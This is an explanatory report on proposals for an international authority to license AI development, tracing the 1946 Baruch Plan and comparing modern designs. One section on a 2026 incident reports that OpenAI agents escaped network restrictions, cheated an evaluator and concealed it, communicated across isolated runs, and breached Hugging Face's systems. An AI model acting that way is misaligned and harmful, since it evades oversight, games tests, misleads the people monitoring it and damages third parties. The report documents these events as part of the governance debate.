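# An international authority to license AI development: designs, oversight, and coverage of biological and chemical weapons

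## What is an international AI development authority, and why do people propose one?

An international AI development authority is a proposed treaty body that would have power over the development of advanced AI in every country. It would license the work, inspect it, and forbid research that its members judged too dangerous. Some advocates want it to eventually oversee nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well.

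The name comes from Rufo Guerreschi's 2024 essay *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* and copies the name of the International Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. Other writers have proposed similar bodies under other names, and "the authority" here refers to any of them.

### Chips, training runs and weapons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers make these systems through training runs, which are long computations that set a model's internal parameters. The size of a run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold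 a year since 2020.

Arithmetic on that scale requires specialised chips. One NVIDIA H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity, can perform up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take one chip some 16,000 years and 100,000 chips about two months. Real chips run well below their peak rate, so the real times are longer. Developers therefore install chips by the hundred thousand in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, seventeen times its capacity two years earlier. That hardware drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

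Few organisations own such machinery. Five American companies held 71% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025. China's share is much smaller. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Proposals for an authority rely on this concentration. Inspectors can find and visit a building that uses as much power as a city, but a finished model is a computer file that anyone who has it can copy.

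Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. It is still hypothetical, and much of the alarm in this debate concerns it. "Weapons of mass destruction" has a settled meaning at the United Nations, where a commission on conventional arms defined the term in 1948 and the General Assembly still relied on that wording in the 1990s. The definition, as given in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), covers "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Because that last category is defined by effect rather than mechanism, it could in principle include a weapon that depends on AI.

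### How a treaty produces an inspector

States would create an international AI authority by negotiating and ratifying a treaty. The treaty would set up an organisation with a staff and a governing board, and require members to give it information and access. Most proposals point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 181 member states and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare its whole stock of certain nuclear materials, along with the related facilities. Inspectors then check the declaration using visits, monitoring equipment, environmental samples and satellite pictures. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and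 the Iran Case* explains that the agency's statute requires inspectors to report a breach to the director-general, who must pass the report to a board of 35 countries. If the board confirms the breach, it must report it to the UN Security Council, which decides on any sanctions. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, it could confirm that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

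### Why people want one

In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three global threats. He said a race between developers was making them worse. He called for licences and international agreements but did not name a single world body to run them.

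Misuse is a concern because building a weapon takes expert knowledge as well as materials, and an AI system that gives expert help to anyone who asks removes part of that obstacle. At the same meeting, France told the Security Council that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If France is right, strict domestic laws only partly protect a country, since a terrorist can use a model from another country.

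*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" for cases where an AI system acts on its own and people have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. This could happen if a system has a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that permit it. Guerreschi adds a reason to expect the capability to grow quickly: unlike nuclear technology, AI helps its makers build more powerful versions of itself.

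Part of the complaint about power is that too few people get to decide. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Most governments have little say either. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven rich countries had joined all seven of the main international initiatives on AI, while a hundred states had joined none. An authority with wide membership would give those hundred states a vote on rules that are now made without them.

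Advocates want a treaty rather than voluntary restraint because they see firms and countries as caught in a race. A firm that stops for six months of safety tests may lose customers and staff to a rival that carries on. A government that holds its own firms back may hand the lead to another country. Each might prefer that everyone slow down but still refuse to do so alone. A treaty would change this only if every party could see that the others were complying, which is what the inspectors are for. In the speech, Bengio rejects part of this argument, insisting that the companies chose to race and could slow down if they wished. He adds, "However, we shouldn't count on it." The case for outside control holds either way, since it assumes only that the firms will not stop voluntarily.

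Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of other treaties to explain why one body might be better than many. Separate regimes can work against each other. For example, from 1987 the ozone treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Separate regimes also favour rich countries, because a small country cannot afford to send experts to every forum.

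### Why others do not

The American government opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Such warnings rest on the view that national regulators, ordinary courts and competition between firms will handle AI better than an international authority would.

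Leaving AI regulation to national law has several advantages. Such law can already be enforced. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring, and carries fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, while no international body has comparable power over AI developers. Several regulators working in parallel can also try different rules and copy what succeeds, and a mistake by one of them does not bind the whole world. A world body would need to get its rules right the first time. It would also hold more power than any company, since it could forbid a line of research everywhere at once. Guerreschi, who admires the 1946 plan, concedes that the plan would have amounted to a world federal government and that it lacked checks and balances.

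Cihon and colleagues also give historical evidence against a single authority. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a round of tariff cuts; the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. At the recent rate of growth, training runs would become more than a hundred times larger in the three years it took to negotiate Kyoto. Strict rules also tend to drive away the states that matter most. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States left anyway. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and a weak institution can prevent a better one from being created.

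Other critics doubt that the nuclear model carries over to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but that an AI system's capabilities offer nothing comparable to measure. The model has broken down even with uranium, since the IAEA found and reported Iran's violations but could not keep its inspectors in the country. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, by June 2026 Iran had kept the agency out of its most sensitive sites for a year, and nobody could account for 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) adds that the United States and Israel had attacked some of those facilities in June 2025, and that almost all inspection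 in the country stopped when they attacked again in February 2026.

This does not settle the matter, because national regulation has gaps too. Europe's bans restrict what people do with AI but set no limit on what a system may be able to do, and European law cannot stop a dangerous training run in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia. If most harm from AI stays within borders and leaves time for courts to respond, national regulation looks like the better choice. If harm crosses borders quickly and cannot be undone, advocates of an international authority have an argument that their opponents have not answered. Cihon and colleagues are undecided for a different reason. They think a well-designed central body could help, but getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having none.

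### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 both sides acquired a real case to argue about. It involved AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN panel's brief of September 2026, reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past the restrictions on their network access. They exchanged messages between runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator, and took steps to conceal the cheating. (The panel uses words such as "cheat" to describe observable behaviour, without meaning to credit the software with a mind.) They also compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes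 Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public register of incidents, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and records that OpenAI did not notice it for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models.

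Advocates of international control cite the episode because Bengio and others had warned for years that the three conditions for loss of control might one day occur together. In Bengio's judgement they now had, "in a real system, not a laboratory". The episode also damaged an outside company that had no part in the tests. The panel concludes more broadly that a failure at one company can spread to other companies and countries, and that no single firm or government sees enough of these incidents to recognise every pattern. That is an argument for at least a shared reporting system. The panel made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. Bengio both co-chairs the panel and campaigns for licences, which is a reason for some caution, but the account rests on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates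 AI models.

Critics accept the facts but dispute the lesson drawn from them. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system did what its makers had built it to do. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate routes to it and enforced its rules weakly, which led to harmful shortcuts. Their remedy is corporate liability, which already exists. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents will give the company a legal defence. They list US inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, none of which requires a treaty.

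The two readings are closer than they sound, because the panel also says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. A company's neglect of its own safeguards is a reason for outside oversight, whatever one thinks of misaligned goals. It is less clear that the oversight has to be international. A competent American regulator with access to OpenAI's test environment might have caught the problem just as well as a world authority, and nothing in the record suggests otherwise. A national or global licensing rule that applied only when a company released a product would not have covered the model mainly responsible, which was a research system that OpenAI had kept for internal use.

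## What did the 1946 plan for an atomic authority contain, and why was it not adopted?

In 1946, Americans designed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the dangerous steps between uranium ore and a bomb, starting at the mine, and license the safer work that remained. Its control would have begun earlier in the process than an AI licensing rule that takes effect only when a company releases a product. Governments argued over the plan at the United Nations for more than three years and never created the authority.

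### The mandate of January 1946

The UN General Assembly passed resolution 1(I) on 24 January 1946 with no votes against. The resolution set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission to make proposals on four subjects: exchange of basic science, control of atomic energy to ensure that countries used it only for peaceful purposes, elimination of atomic weapons "and of all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", and safeguards, including inspection, to protect states that followed the rules.

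Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, traces the wording to a compromise made when the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow a month earlier. On security matters, the Soviet Union wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The United States wanted the commission to work "by separate stages", each of which would build confidence for the next. Both clauses were included, and the talks later stalled over them.

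### Why inspection alone would not do

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, needed a position to take to the commission, so he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary. The committee asked five consultants to study the problem. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led them. The best known was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Their report is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

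*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the scheme its consultants had started with, which seemed obvious at the time. Under that scheme, each country would develop atomic energy for itself, promise not to make bombs, and let inspectors in to check. After seven weeks the consultants agreed unanimously that this offered no prospect of security. Producing electricity from uranium involves most of the same steps as making bombs from it. An inspector in a national plant would therefore see mainly lawful work and have to guess what the owners meant to do with the product.

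Inspecting a single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would take about 300 people, who would have to check staff as well as meters and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did nothing but inspect would also fall behind the science, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that ran on a principle they had never heard of. Large numbers of foreigners asking questions in mines and factories would cause resentment everywhere, including in the United States.

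The consultants worried most about rivalry between governments. If a treaty let governments stockpile uranium and build plants, each would have grounds to suspect the others of preparing to break it, and that suspicion would be a reason to start secret work. Inspectors would be trying to contain a rivalry that the treaty had not removed.

### Owning the dangerous work and licensing the rest

The consultants proposed that only the authority be allowed to mine and refine uranium, separate its isotopes, or run reactors that make plutonium. A government caught doing any of these things would have broken the treaty whatever its intentions, so inspectors would not have to judge what those intentions were. This was practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants also believed that its ores occurred in few enough kinds of place for one organisation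 to control them. They wrote that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron.

The authority would also do its own research, eventually including research on explosives. This was partly to help its staff recognise new ways to make a bomb, and partly to attract good scientists, who might not join an agency that only did policing. Inspectors who were also researchers could give useful advice to the plants they visited, which might make them more welcome.

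Nations and companies would keep the activities that the consultants judged safe, under licence from the authority, including small research reactors, the production of radioactive materials, and some power generation. Much of this depended on "denaturing", or contaminating reactor fuel so that it would still produce power but could not readily be used in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this is not technically possible, although experts at the time believed it was. The line between safe and dangerous work therefore rested partly on a mistake, though the consultants had said that the line would need constant revision.

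The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if each government seized those on its own soil, none would get far ahead. A government that seized a plant would still need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. One consultant imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" expelling the authority's staff, and the other members going to war with conventional weapons, with the plant as their first target. The plan was meant to give countries warning and time to act, but it contained no penalties because the consultants thought these were a matter for politicians.

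### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His speech to the commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) kept the consultants' framework but changed it in several places.

Under Baruch's version, the authority would own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security", and would control, inspect and license all others. It would promote peaceful uses, lead the world in atomic research, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Its representatives would have free access to do their work. Baruch was less strict about mines, giving the authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium under arrangements that could vary from one deposit to another. Wu attributes this change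 to pressure from American business. Mining executives lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and one of his advisers argued that it violated the rights of private enterprise.

His main addition was punishment. He listed five offences that should carry severe and certain penalties:

- having or using an atomic bomb;
- having or separating material fit for one;
- seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed;
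- wilfully interfering with the authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Under Baruch's plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate in the Council could use up whatever warning the authority had given. Acheson's committee and the consultants all opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time, but Truman sided with Baruch.

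Baruch also proposed to bring the system into force in stages, though here he was following others. The resolution already called for stages, and Acheson's committee had made the consultants write a section on them. Vannevar Bush, a committee member and the government's wartime head of research, pointed out that the United States had sent its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Acheson's letter introducing the report sets out how the Americans might release what they knew:

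1. During the talks, they would disclose enough for other governments to judge the plan. This might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb project by as much as a year.
2. Once the authority existed, they would hand over most of the remaining science.
3. When it was ready to run plants, they would add the industrial know-how.
4. They would reveal how to build a bomb only at the end.

Control of physical things would follow a similar order, from raw materials to production plants to explosives. The letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch promised that it would stop and would dispose of its existing bombs once "an adequate system" of control was working. He did not say what would count as adequate or who would decide.

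### Did the plan cover biological and chemical weapons?

The texts do not support the claim, sometimes made by later writers, that the 1946 plan would have extended to biological and chemical weapons.

The commission's mandate covered "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction." This phrase is broad enough to include biological and chemical weapons, although the resolution names neither and the UN did not define weapons of mass destruction until two years later. Byrnes used similar words in his instructions to Acheson's committee, but the committee limited its work to atomic energy.

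Baruch told the commission that no country would give up a winning weapon without some guarantee against the illegal use of others, "bacteriological, biological, gas", and perhaps against war itself. If the world could control the atom, he said, it was "reasonable to hope" that it could also prevent the use of other weapons of mass destruction. But the plan's fourteen numbered measures deal only with atomic energy, covering uranium and thorium, production plants, explosives, licences, inspection, staff, stages and disclosure. None of them gives the authority power over germs or poison gas, and the five offences do not mention them either.

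The American plan deliberately proposed only an atomic authority. According to Wu, Baruch had wanted to use the talks to seek disarmament in all weapons. Byrnes told him that including other weapons in this assignment would be "a serious mistake", and a member of the Senate's atomic energy committee advised him to "stick to his knitting". In its last report, in 1948, the commission still treated control of other weapons of mass destruction as something that might one day follow if atomic control succeeded. People who now want one body for all such weapons can cite the resolution in support of that goal, but Baruch's plan contains no design for such a body.

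### The Soviet answer and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would then work out how to check compliance, and another would arrange exchanges of scientific information. The proposal also kept the veto.

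Under the Soviet proposals, the United States, the only country with atomic weapons, would have disarmed before anyone had agreed on a method of inspection. Joseph Nogee, a historian whom Wu quotes, thought that the proposals "really constituted no plan at all" because they left the form of control so vague. Later Soviet offers were a little more specific. They allowed periodic inspections of declared sites, but no resident inspectors, and included almost nothing on hidden sites. Gromyko rejected the American plan both as a whole and in its parts. He argued that international ownership would let the authority meddle in a country's internal life.

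While the diplomats were deadlocked, a committee of scientists from the delegations examined the technical side of control. It reported in the autumn of 1946 that nothing in the available facts suggested that effective control was technologically impossible. The committee's information came mostly from the United States, and the Soviet member treated the conclusion as hypothetical on the grounds that this information was incomplete.

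At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council then had only eleven members, so Wu must be right to place it in the commission.) Everyone understood the abstentions as a refusal, and a control system would have been pointless without the Soviet Union. Baruch resigned. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

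The commission nevertheless produced a second report in September 1947, which tried to both define and limit the authority's power. The authority would own nuclear material only as a trustee for the member states. The treaty, not the authority's staff, would fix how plants and stockpiles were distributed around the world. The report also included procedures for warrants, which a court might have to grant before inspectors searched for secret work. This time the Soviet Union voted against the report. In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but had no power to impose it.

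The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November. The test removed whatever leverage the American monopoly had provided, but the commission had already given up fifteen months earlier. Some American officials had badly misjudged how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had guessed twenty years, while Bush and his colleague James Conant had said three or four.

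### Why it failed

The public quarrel was about the veto, and Baruch has taken much of the blame for it. Several Americans thought at the time that the issue mattered little. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, with or without a vote in the Council. That seems right for a violation by a great power, where any serious penalty would have meant war. Baruch's rule might have been more useful against a smaller country with a powerful ally. The United States was also inconsistent about the veto. In 1948 the Senate's foreign relations committee noted that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of force.

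There may have been room for a compromise on the veto. In 1947 the Soviet delegation suggested that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, thought that the Americans should have found out what this meant. The veto dispute soured the talks but was not the main obstacle. Even if it had been settled, the Soviet Union would still have opposed international ownership and the inspections that the majority wanted.

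The order of steps was harder to fix. One of the authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, while the United States would give up its bombs last. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secret of its research progress, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have walked away after the early stages having given up little. Gromyko's order had the same fault in reverse, since the United States would have lost its bombs in three months in exchange for a promise. According to Bechhoefer, the United States had demobilised so far by January 1947 that even Soviet acceptance of the American plan would have left it "naked".

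Inspection posed a similar dilemma. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Soviet Union would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat, because a map of its atomic sites could also be used to choose targets. This fear had some basis, since several American generals and newspaper columnists argued in those years for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

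Mistrust made every step look riskier. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring early in 1946, and the Americans tested a bomb at Bikini less than a month after Baruch's speech. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. That is fair but incomplete, because Moscow objected more specifically to American control. American allies dominated the UN, and a Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

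It is also possible that neither government meant to reach agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe report that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They describe Soviet motives in much the same way, but add that the Soviets also hoped to learn about the American programme. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. After August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. But Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed their plan could work.

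They judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing any one of them would probably not have saved the plan. Better diplomacy would not have been enough. Agreement would have required a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 and had more accommodating successors, or one where the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both atomic and conventional arms.

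This is persuasive, but the evidence is weaker on the Soviet side. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. If the historians are right about Stalin, his decision explains the outcome in 1946 almost by itself, but we can learn little from it about other leaders or technologies. The problem of who goes first is more general, because it would have arisen even between two sincere governments, and it would arise for any governments that tried to put AI under a common authority while one of them was ahead.

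In other respects AI looks like a harder case. Private firms develop it, it already has great commercial value in many countries, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect compliance to be harder to check. The negotiators of 1946 had also seen two cities destroyed, which made the danger plain to everybody. A country that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops bringing an advantage. They did think in 2021, however, that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1946 and that their interests were less directly opposed.

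*you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. The new agency was much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. It inspects plants that countries own and run, which is close to the arrangement Lilienthal's consultants had rejected. The consultants were too pessimistic in one respect, since governments have let the agency's inspectors into nuclear plants for decades, though Iran's exclusion of the inspectors is closer to what they feared.

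## What designs have been drawn up for AI?

Proposals for AI institutions have drawn on both the IAEA, which inspects other people's work, and the 1946 plan, under which an international authority would have done the dangerous work itself. Some proposals are more drastic and would ban everyone from doing the most advanced work for now.

### Regulating other people's work

"An IAEA for AI" usually means a body that leaves development to companies and governments and monitors their work. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, suggested a similar body in a 2023 post, *Governance of superintelligence*. An international authority would oversee projects above some level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict how developers released them. The same year, The Elders, a group of former presidents and diplomats, called for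 a global architecture modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. They warned that the permissive rules under which the internet developed would be inadequate for AI, and that the industry could not regulate itself.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) describes a regulator in much more detail. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not firms. A country would first pass its own rules for AI developers, including rules on licensing and liability, that met an international minimum. The organisation would check that national regulators enforced those rules before certifying the country. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell them chips. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities,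 which inspect airlines.

This design would be easier for governments to accept than a world inspectorate, because no foreign official would need to enter a company's laboratory. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator behind it, and the scheme covers only civilian AI, so military laboratories would be exempt. The penalty is lost trade, which would deter a small exporting country much more than the United States.

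The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposes an even lighter Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, which would be closer to a set of common standards than to an authority. According to the Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, countries would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on ways to respond together, without "heavy-handed regulation".

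Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired The Elders when they made their appeal. She returned to the subject in September 2026 with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance with the 1993 treaty banning those weapons. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson and Üzümcü had both signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning limits that would bind every provider of advanced AI, and to back them with robust enforcement. These limits would build on existing international frameworks and on promises companies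 have already made.

Üzümcü worked at the OPCW, whose inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. This makes it in one way a better precedent for AI than the IAEA, whose work centres on a few rare materials. However, nobody has a test for dangerous AI models equivalent to the ones chemists use to detect banned substances in a sample.

### One laboratory for everyone

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) revived the other idea of 1946 in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. MAGIC would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly fund it, keep it highly secure, make safety its priority and share the benefits among themselves. They would also enforce a moratorium on advanced development everywhere else. Companies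 could still build narrow systems, which do one kind of task.

As with uranium, a monopoly would spare inspectors from guessing at motives. The members would also have no reason to race each other, and they would have somewhere to employ the researchers whom the moratorium put out of work.

The atomic plan would have guarded against seizure by scattering plants among many countries. This would not protect an AI laboratory in the same way, because a government that seized one site might get a copy of the finished model, and a thief could steal a copy without seizing a site. A monopoly would remove the pressure to hurry, but the consortium's scientists would still have to work out how to control what they built, and if they failed, no other institution would have the expertise to notice.

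Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would ever agree, and do not draft the laws that a moratorium would need. These omissions matter because the moratorium is the harder half of the proposal. Policing it would require much the same monitoring of chips and data centres as a complete halt.

### Guerreschi's three agencies

Guerreschi's plan combines a regulator with a laboratory, but his 2024 essay is mostly about how to write the treaty and covers neither institution in much detail. To avoid the veto, he would begin outside the Security Council with a constituent assembly, a meeting held to write a founding charter. His model is the American constitution. Two states convened three others at Annapolis in 1786, a convention wrote the text the following year, and it came into force after nine of the thirteen states ratified it. Guerreschi accepts that the consent of the five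 veto powers may be essential, but wants it to come at the end of the process.

Under the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which Guerreschi's Geneva association launched in 2023, the assembly would meet only after more than fifty states had joined, together accounting for at least half the world's population and half its economic output. Votes would depend on population and GDP until poorer countries had caught up in literacy and internet access.

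The output threshold undermines some of the plan's logic. The United States and China together produce a little over 40% of the world's output at market exchange rates, an imbalance far greater than any the American states faced in 1787. If neither joined, the assembly could begin only once countries with nearly nine-tenths of the remaining output had signed up. It would then be writing rules for frontier AI without the two countries that do most of the work on it.

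Guerreschi's funding request, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, describes the three-part organisation that the treaty would create.

In Guerreschi's design, an AI Safety Agency would set and enforce safety standards worldwide. This is the part of the design that resembles the IAEA, though the agency would have enforcement powers that the IAEA lacks.

A Global Public Benefit AI Lab would develop safe AI, with states and private companies as partners. Countries that joined early would get access to advanced AI that they could not build alone, as an incentive to join. These descriptions do not give the laboratory a monopoly like the one MAGIC would have. The initiative's fact sheet puts the cost at more than $15 billion, while the funding request puts it at "several hundred billion dollars". Whether the laboratory could compete depends on which figure is right. Sixteen H100 chips cost about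 half a million dollars in 2025, so $15 billion would have bought about 480,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff. OpenAI had more than three times that capacity at the end of 2025.

An IT Security Agency would make sure that governments could trust the computers and communications the other two relied on. It builds on Guerreschi's earlier scheme for certifying diplomatic communications and the controls of critical infrastructure. Any authority that inspected AI laboratories would collect their most valuable secrets, so members would need some assurance that rivals could not read them.

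An organisation that runs both a regulator and a laboratory has a conflict of interest. The Safety Agency would have to judge the Lab's work by the same standards as everyone else's, while the organisation's appeal to new members depended on the Lab's success. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the commission in two in 1974. Separate agencies within one organisation would help a little if each had its own budget and chief.

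According to the essay, the 1946 plan would eventually have had power over biological and chemical agents, but Guerreschi does not claim such power for the AI body. His initiative expresses only the hope that success with AI would "serve as a model" for governing other dangerous technologies.

### What the coalition has achieved, and who pays for it

Guerreschi and six non-governmental organisations announced the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in September 2024. The founders include the World Federalist Movement, which coordinated the campaign for the International Criminal Court, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The coalition now has ten member organisations.

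The original plan was to recruit three to seven states by December 2024 and up to thirty by November 2025. Guerreschi reported meetings with several governments, mainly African and European, and with ambassadors in Geneva. But the coalition names no member state in its accounts of its progress, and around the end of 2025 it stopped using the recruitment of states as its main strategy. It now focuses on about a dozen people it thinks could persuade President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China. This nearly reverses the order in the 2024 essay, in which the great powers came last.

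The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI says it has since written a 356-page memo that profiles people with influence on Trump's AI policy and suggests how to win over each of them. It reports making more than 85 contacts on a tour of the United States in October 2025, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also reports holding a round table in Washington in September 2026, followed by private consultations. It says it has "working channels" to four of the twelve people it most wants to reach. This is the coalition's own account, and it describes access without showing that any official has changed position.

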